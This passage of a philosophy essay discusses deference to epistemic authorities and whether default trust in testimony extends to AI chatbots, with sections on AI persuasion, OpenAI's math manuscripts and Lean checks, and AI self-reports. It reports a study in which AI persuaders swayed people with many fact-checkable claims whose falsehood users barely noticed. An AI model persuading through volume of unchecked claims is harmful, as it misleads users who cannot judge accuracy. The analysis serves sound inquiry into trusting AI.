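|---|---|---|
| Hearer right | 133 | 7 |
| Hearer wrong | 57 | 3 |

The hearer and the authority disagree on 64 questions, and the authority is right on 57 of them, or 89 per cent. If the hearer knows only that they disagree, she should accept his answer.

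Now suppose that she answers 100 questions by following the authority on all but four, where she feels sure that he is wrong. She is right about one of the four and wrong about three. Following him throughout would have given her 95 correct answers, so she ends up with 93. She is better than chance at spotting his mistakes, since four questions picked at random would include fewer than one of them on average. But to gain by overruling him, she has to be right more than half the times she does it.

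If she had been right three times out of four, she would have finished with 97. For that she needs some sign that distinguishes his mistakes from her own. When they disagree, the odds are 57 to 7 in his favour, so a feeling of certainty would have to be more than eight times as common when she is right as when she is wrong to make her more likely to be right than he is. A layperson's confidence about an expert subject is rarely that informative, but seeing that the doctor has picked up another patient's chart might be.

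The hearer could also be more reliable than the authority on particular questions, such as whether a tablet made her dizzy. But if she is right 99 per cent of the time on ten of the 100 questions, and the authority is as reliable on those ten as on the rest, answering them herself adds less than half a correct answer on average. She gains much more if the authority is bad at those ten.

This counts against Zagzebski's advice to follow an expert "all of the time", but it does not refute Raz, whose advice is weaker and assumes that the hearer has no other relevant information. Zagzebski supports her advice with experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash red or green. If green comes up 75 per cent of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to choose green about three-quarters of the time, which would make them right only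 62.5 per cent of the time if the order is random.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that people could do as well as the rats without discarding any reasons, by giving the authority's word so much weight that it always outweighs their other reasons. She also suggests rules that would do better than always following the authority, such as following him unless one is certain, or knows, that he is wrong.

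Her first reply is right, because Raz's argument is about which answer to accept, not whether the hearer's own reasons still count. The alternative rules are less helpful. A hearer who overruled the authority only when she *knew* he was wrong would never do worse as a result, but she can't follow this rule unless she can tell knowing from feeling sure, and the hearer who fell to 93 felt sure all four times.

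#### How confident should she be?

The same figures create a different problem for preemption. When the hearer and the authority agree, their answer is right in 133 cases out of 136, or about 98 per cent. When they disagree, the authority is right in 89 per cent. A hearer who ignored her own opinion would be 95 per cent confident in both cases. She would still accept the right answer just as often, but she would be overconfident whenever they disagreed, which could matter if she was deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz argue formally, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, that Grundmann's version is false given some reasonable assumptions about reliability.

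Grundmann could reply that the calculation treats the hearer as a separate source of information. If the authority has already considered all her evidence, whatever misled him has probably misled her too. In the extreme case, she disagrees with him equally often whether he is right or wrong. If she is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, she is right in only about three of the ten cases he gets wrong, rather than the seven in the table. A disagreement then gives her no evidence about whether he is right, and she should remain 95 per cent confident in his answer.

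How much weight a hearer should give her own opinion depends on where it came from. A patient who disagrees with her radiologist based on the same scan should probably ignore her own reading. But if she disagrees because she remembers a fall she never told him about, she has evidence he didn't use.

### When an authority says something outrageous

Lackey's main objection is that preemption leaves a hearer unable to reject obvious falsehoods. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has plenty of evidence against this, but if his testimony replaces it, she should believe him.

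Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski says the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because she is surer that this is too many pills than that he is an authority. Lackey objects that the patient is then weighing her own reasons against the doctor's word, which preemption forbids.

Grundmann agrees with Lackey here, even though he defends preemption. If the patient's medical reasons don't count, she can't use them to remove the doctor's authority. Similarly, someone who learns that red lamps are shining on the widgets can't refute this by pointing out that the widgets look red.

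His own solution is that an authority replaces only those of the hearer's reasons that fall within the authority's field. The patient can still reason that if doctors ever prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, she would have heard about it. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, a listener can use physics to reject the forecast. If a doctor tells a patient that she isn't in pain, she can rely on what she feels, because the doctor can't feel it. The woman in church may know that most other moral authorities disagree with her pastor.

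Grundmann admits that this solution fails in an isolated community. If the woman has no access to other moral authorities, he thinks she should believe the pastor. An isolated patient would likewise have no reason to reject the 4,000 pills, although she might reasonably want a second opinion before taking them. He accepts these results because rational beliefs can be false. But his conditions may not require the woman to believe the pastor, even in isolation. She has known men and women all her life, and if she has reason to think the pastor hasn't considered what she has seen, his testimony doesn't replace that evidence.

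Grundmann also argues that a claim can seem outrageous without being likely to be false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers her the chance to switch. Switching raises her chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet Grundmann cites research in which about 85 per cent of people didn't switch. A hearer who rejected every expert claim that seemed obviously wrong would reject the true claim that switching is better.

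A hearer who relies on her sense of the absurd faces a serious difficulty, because the more advanced an informant is, the more of his true statements are likely to seem absurd to her. But she can test the puzzle with three playing cards. Even if absurdity isn't a good enough reason to disbelieve an expert, it can be a good reason to look for a way to check the claim or to ask someone else.

Lackey also objects that, even if the authority says nothing absurd, a hearer who always defers has little reason to collect evidence or listen to other views. If she later discovers that her authority was a fraud, she may have almost nothing left to base her beliefs on. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that even some qualified versions of preemption can't explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority.

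### Experts as advisers

Lackey proposes that hearers treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else the hearer knows. Jurors do this when they hear experts from both sides. A good adviser also explains her reasons, listens to the hearer's concerns and answers questions.

In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only reason is that a competent colleague, who reviewed his tests, gave her the diagnosis without any details. Lackey thinks Matilda may well know that he has cancer, but shouldn't simply assert it as his doctor because she couldn't answer his questions about it. This suggests that an expert's job involves more than being right.

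Lackey thinks this model makes it easier to choose between experts who disagree. A patient who can't tell which surgeon is right can still tell which one listens better and explains the options more clearly. These qualities are valuable, but they may have little to do with being right, especially when the patient can't judge whether the explanation is accurate, so she might still choose the worse surgeon.

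The adviser model also has to account for hearers who have almost no evidence of their own. A person who knows nothing about gunshot residue, for example, has nothing to compare with a forensic scientist's conclusion. Lackey answers that this person may still have evidence that the scientist is reliable, and that this evidence may be strong enough to settle the matter. The adviser model and preemption then lead to the same belief. The main practical difference is that Lackey's hearer can still weigh evidence that turns up later.

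#### Learning to understand

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, raises a problem about cases where the hearer and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. Suppose a student has proved that there is no largest prime number, and her teacher then tells her that he believes it too. Under preemption, she should now believe the theorem because he does, and no longer because of her proof. This seems to leave her worse off, since the proof shows her why the theorem is true. According to Grundmann, Jäger thinks an expert's main virtue is the ability to help laypeople understand.

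Grundmann replies that relying on the teacher is safer, because the student may have reached the right answer by luck. He thinks she can pursue understanding after accepting what the teacher says, by practising the reasoning without basing her belief on it. Once her reasoning regularly leads to the teacher's answers, she has become an expert and can rely on it.

This is a sensible way to train a student, though it requires her to distrust a proof she may fully understand. It is less useful to a hearer who will never catch up with the informant. He can give her a simplified explanation that she may feel she understands, but she still couldn't tell whether the parts he left out contained a mistake.

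Another argument for preemption is that trusting someone means making oneself vulnerable to them, so a hearer who trusts an authority must stop using her own reasons even as a backup. Jäger rejects this argument in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*. Ordinary trust doesn't seem to require giving up one's own reasons, since a climber can trust her partner and still glance at the knot.

### Does superiority replace the default?

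These accounts apply only when the hearer has grounds for regarding the speaker as an authority. Hardwig's layperson needs good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. Zagzebski's hearer must judge that she will do better by following the authority, and Grundmann's hearer must have some reason, which may be fallible, to consider the speaker an expert. These grounds sound like the positive reasons that reductionists require, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hardwig as a non-reductionist.

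Hardwig describes a patient who finds a good cardiologist by asking other doctors, and says this only extends her dependence on experts. She has positive reasons to trust the cardiologist, but they rest on testimony, so they aren't the kind reductionists want. The label "default acceptance" therefore fits her trust better than it first appears to.

Grounds for treating a speaker as an authority can also justify believing the speaker against one's own judgement, which default entitlement can't do. Suppose a woman has no idea whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and a stranger in the queue at the chemist's tells her not to. Presumptive Right allows her to believe him. But if she clearly remembers reading that the combination is safe, her memory is a rebutting defeater, and the default no longer entitles her to believe him. If the pharmacist gives her the same warning,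 what she knows about pharmacists is a reason to discount her memory. It doesn't follow that she needs grounds for treating the speaker as an authority when she has no contrary judgement.

Complete deference looks odd when the informant has no such advantage. In *Expert Deference About The Epistemic and Its Metaepistemological Significance*, Palmira imagines John, Ann and Joanie in a room, where Joanie believes that there are five people. John asks Ann whether Joanie's belief counts as knowledge, and adopts her answer. John can see and think as well as Ann can, so it is natural to wonder why he is asking her.

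Non-reductionists can allow that testimony accepted by default gives a hearer grounds for treating someone as an authority. If a hospital receptionist says that Dr Lowe is a heart specialist, a patient may believe this and then defer to Dr Lowe about her heart. It is more troubling if the informant supplies the grounds himself. Suppose a man makes a claim about the patient's heart and adds that he knows far more than she does, so she should ignore her own opinion. If she may accept this by default, anyone can gain authority over her just by saying the same. Unlike Dr Hale, whose warning discredited another doctor, this man is discrediting the hearer herself. She should therefore have some reason that doesn't come from him before she sets her own judgement aside. This requirement resembles the reductionists' condition, but it applies only to the extra trust needed to set her judgement aside,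 and somebody else's testimony could still satisfy it.

#### What an authority believes and what he says

Evidence that a speaker is more capable than the hearer usually concerns what he knows, not whether he is honest. McMyler points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski's first cases are about the authority of another person's *belief*, not testimony. A hearer normally learns only what the speaker says.

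Suppose the authority still believes the right answer to 95 of 100 questions, but on ten of them he says the opposite of what he believes. If he is as accurate on those ten as on the rest, he gives about 86 correct answers. The hearer would get 70 right on her own, so she still does better by always following him than by always ignoring him. But on the ten questions where he lies, he is right less than once on average, and she would be right seven times. If she could identify those questions from what he stood to gain, and answered them herself, she would get between 92 and 93 right.

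Grundmann's version allows her to use such evidence, because a person's motives for lying about medicine aren't a medical matter. But the first sign of dishonesty may lie within the expert's field. The client with the cabinet might begin to suspect her adviser because the fund he recommends looks like a bad investment. Preemption requires her to disregard that judgement because it is about investments, and she may have no other clue that he is cheating her. Lackey argues in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* that predatory experts pose a problem for both the original and the modified versions of preemption.

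Weighing her own judgement against her adviser's has a drawback too, since a client who knows little about investments will also suspect honest advisers. But she can act on her suspicion without first deciding that the fund is bad, by leaving her money where it is and showing the recommendation to someone who earns nothing from the sale.

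## Does default acceptance extend to AI systems that outperform their users?

A client who distrusts her pension adviser could ask a chatbot whether the fund he recommends looks sensible, and its answer might be better than his. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce their own replies. On some subjects, chatbots now outperform most of their users. But Presumptive Right covers only testimony, so if a chatbot's answer isn't testimony, the rule gives the client no right to believe it.

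### Informants and instruments

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, uses Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker's distinction between informants and mere sources of information. An informant tells people things, and her hearers can ask whether she is sincere and in a position to know. A thermometer is a mere source of information, and people ask whether it is calibrated but not whether it is honest.

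There are two main reasons to class chatbots with instruments such as thermometers rather than with human informants. When a pharmacist tells a customer that two drugs are safe together, she means him to believe it, and she has to answer for it if she is wrong. A language model can produce the same sentence, but it is doubtful that it means anything by it, and no professional body can strike it off. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention several philosophers who deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions in the way humans do. Two of them, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, use "quasi-testimony" for device output that people use much like testimony, although the device isn't a person who can be responsible for it.

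Sometimes a person or company takes that responsibility instead. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results whose arguments came from an AI system, and wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that "we take responsibility for their correctness". Readers of those proofs could rely on ordinary testimony from OpenAI rather than from the AI system.

Petruzella defends the opposite view by pointing to how people treat chatbots. They challenge a chatbot's answers, which they wouldn't do with a thermometer's readings. They also accept its corrections, act on what it tells them and get annoyed when it is evasive. He limits the claim to ordinary conversation, since a researcher may treat every output as data to verify. He answers the objection that users are only pretending to have a conversation by asking why they keep doing it.

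This shows that many people treat chatbots as informants, but not that what chatbots tell them is usually true, and Petruzella doesn't claim that it does. He asks only that people evaluate AI statements by the same procedures as other testimony, which is a much weaker claim than that they have a right to believe them. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, largely set the dispute aside. They define an "epistemic AI agent" by its behavior. It pursues goals such as finding things out without constant human input, and it affects what people know. They note that on reliabilist views, a system's output can be justified without an intention behind it if the system reliably tracks the truth.

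#### What depends on the label

If the chatbot's answer is an instrument reading, the client needs evidence about the instrument. A guest who steps on an unfamiliar bathroom scale has such evidence, even if she seems to trust it by default, because she knows what scales are for and how well they usually work. She would learn almost nothing from an unlabelled dial on a wall with its needle at 40. Evidence about an instrument can come from testimony, such as the maker's leaflet, so the client needs less than reductionists require of a hearer. She still needs some evidence, though, whereas Presumptive Right requires none of a hearer.

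If an AI system's answer is testimony, users might be entitled to accept it by default, but only if the arguments for default entitlement apply to AI systems. Reid's argument doesn't, because it appeals to shared human nature. Burge's argument covers any rational source, but it doesn't establish that a rational source would be sincere. Social penalties can't embarrass a program, but they may restrain the company that sells it, which can lose customers and lawsuits over false answers if somebody discovers them.

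The defeater Perrine found in the alien diary case also matters here, because it affects any adult who knows she is dealing with an unfamiliar kind of speaker. The client is better placed than Sam was, because she has probably used chatbots before and caught some of their mistakes. But that experience may not carry over to a new system that reasons much better, since it could make different mistakes and she would notice fewer of them.

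A reflective adult needs some information about the system whether its answer counts as testimony or as an instrument reading. The distinction matters more for a ten-year-old who has never thought about how a chatbot could be wrong. On Perrine's version of non-reductionism, the child has a default right to believe the answer if it is testimony, but not if it is an instrument reading.

### What a user needs before deferring

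Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when someone should defer to a system that is more accurate than human experts. He calls a system an "artificial epistemic authority" for a user if she correctly recognises that it is in a much better position than she is on some subject and can help her with it. He argues that the usual objections to preemption, in which the system's output replaces the user's own reasons, are stronger for AI, even though some systems have excellent records and never get tired. A user who is impressed by the system's record may assume that it has already considered everything she knows. Many systems give no sign when a question is beyond their competence, whereas a human expert might hesitate. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for a diagnosis that comes without reasons has nothing left to base her belief on.

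Lange proposes that a user should defer to an artificial epistemic authority by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations. Suppose a hospital uses a program that reads chest X-rays, and researchers have tested it thoroughly on adults.

- **The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.** The patient is a child.
- **There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.** The program keeps missing fractures in patients with metal implants.
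- **A comparably reliable authority disagrees.** An experienced radiologist sees a tumour that the program didn't report.
- **The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.** The patient mentions a fall that isn't in the notes.

Lange presents this as an alternative to preemption because the user weighs the output with other reasons. The two views differ less in practice than Lange suggests, because the user defers when none of the four situations arises, and the fourth situation is very close to a condition Grundmann had already placed on preemption.

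His default is also very different from Presumptive Right, because it begins only after the system has proved reliable. He requires at least sustained accuracy in the field, a way to keep checking it, and a way for users to detect the four situations. He concludes that few current systems qualify. Programs that read medical images come close when they have passed rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question odd results.

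A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case, because people ask it about subjects as different as pensions and poetry, and it is difficult to say where its tested field ends. The second situation is also least helpful to the users who most need help, since a radiologist might notice a pattern in the program's mistakes but a patient who sees only one scan can't.

Marchal and colleagues say a trustworthy AI agent should have demonstrable competence, falsifiability, and good epistemic behaviour, and should share human goals about knowledge. They also want technical systems that record where information came from. Most users couldn't establish any of this alone. They would have to read what independent testers found, so their positive reasons would rest on testimony, like those of the patient who found her cardiologist by asking other doctors. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of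 AI agents' work may become obsolete, which could weaken expert scrutiny too. If that happens, users will have no competent testimony about the newest systems except from the companies and other AI systems.

### Persuasive answers and true ones

A user who can't find test results for a system might judge it by how well it argues, as Goldman's novice might judge two experts by how well they debate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about how far such an impression can be trusted, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

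In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

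The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI system to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

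The unrestricted systems wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of fact-checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of *accurate* claims.

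The participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Finding a persuader convincing was therefore little evidence that the claims were true.

The result has limits. Whether Britain should adopt a policy isn't simply a factual question, and the researchers didn't randomly vary how accurate the persuaders were. They also told the AI systems to persuade, and a system answering a neutral question might behave differently. Five to ten months later, the average effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. But people often act on advice the same day. In the last experiment, participants could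 give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised donations by about 21 pence over the control chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so this doesn't mean that AI systems are less truthful than people. Participants could barely tell the difference in accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mostly on who builds and deploys the systems. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they face no economic pressure, but the firms that train them do. The client asking about her pension fund would want to know whether the chatbot's owner also sells funds.

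### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is one of the few subjects in which a user can sometimes rely on an answer without knowing about the system that produced it, because a computer can check the answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had been formalised in Lean, a programming language designed for such checks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of those without Lean proofs might contain errors, which is a weaker commitment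 than the responsibility it had accepted in August.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in fourteen other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

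#### What a Lean proof certifies

When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. The reader has to check that the file adds no axioms and never uses the command "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. She also has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem she cares about. If the file passes both checks, she can believe the theorem without trusting the model that produced the proof.

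When Lean accepts a formal proof, the user can't infer that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument in Lean, it found the correct factorisation and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted. A user who took Lean's acceptance as a check on the written argument would have believed a false equation.

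Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between paper and Lean code in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One step in the written paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on). The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five. The paper's claim is therefore stronger than what the code proves, and the two reach their results in different ways. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two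 separate proofs.

This matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to use that step in her own work, but hardly at all to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Lean also doesn't check whether a proof credits its sources. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

#### From the formalised results to the others

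A false theorem can't receive a valid Lean proof, so every false result must be among the unformalised manuscripts. The formalised results are therefore not a random sample, and their success is not a good reason to trust the rest.

A reader can infer little about the unchecked results from the 42 per cent figure, as two invented cases show. In both, 42 of every 100 results have Lean proofs. If 98 of the 100 are true, the other 58 include 56 true results and two false ones, and a reader could trust them almost as much as the checked ones. If only 70 are true, the other 58 include 28 true results and 30 false ones, so any one of them is more likely false than true.

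Expert opinion is closer to the first case. Infobae quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. A better test would be to have specialists read fifty unformalised manuscripts chosen at random, but that would take a long time. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in number theory and Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field and found that seven were relevant, of which only one was formally verified.

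Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would be most useful if it showed how often the model gave a confident but wrong proof rather than no proof. Users need that figure, which a list of successes can't provide, to decide whether to believe the model's next unchecked proof.

Readers who rely on third parties could easily overestimate the support for these results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the breakthroughs as "confirmed by" an advisory group of mathematicians. But according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), OpenAI consulted the group about how to release the work, and this was not an endorsement of the proofs.

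On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had also solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the result, and OpenAI benefits from being believed. If the committee has read the proof and not yet accepted it, a layperson has little reason to accept it.

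### Reports about inner states

An AI system can also make statements about itself, such as "I'm not certain about this" or "I find this problem interesting". Users can check its statements of confidence against its record. If a system says it is "80 per cent sure" of each of a thousand answers, and about 800 turn out to be correct, its stated confidence is good evidence about whether its next answer is correct, whether or not it feels any uncertainty. There is no comparable way to check a statement that the system has experiences.

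Petruzella uses the term "credibility trap" for one difficulty with AI systems' statements about their own consciousness. Whether developers train a system to claim consciousness, deny it, or express uncertainty about it, its statements may only reflect that training.

He nevertheless thinks people are inconsistent. They treat AI output as testimony when it concerns history or law, but dismiss it when it concerns the AI's inner states, where taking it seriously might create moral obligations. They do accept some self-reports, such as statements of uncertainty, and he finds it suspicious that these are the useful ones. He compares this to prejudice against human speakers, in which a hearer discounts what someone says because of her group.

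The comparison is weaker than it looks, because statements of uncertainty are useful for the same reason that they are checkable. Petruzella accepts that factual claims differ from claims about inner states, but thinks the difference is less decisive than it first appears. A defender could reply that doctors rightly believe patients who report pain, even though nobody can check another person's pain. But a doctor has felt pain herself, and knows that her patient has a similar body and learned the word "pain" in similar circumstances. A language model learned from text in which people often describe their feelings, so it could produce the same descriptions whether or not it had feelings. Success in other fields doesn't make these descriptions more credible, since a system could prove hundreds of theorems and still produce false statements about its experiences.

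Petruzella's complaint is more persuasive against people who distrust an AI system's claims to have feelings but accept its denials. If training explains the claims, it can explain the denials equally well, and neither deserves default acceptance. Finding out whether the system has feelings would require evidence that doesn't depend on what it was trained to write, perhaps from studying how it works internally, and a theory of which internal processes indicate experience. The system's endorsement of a theory would be no reason to accept it.
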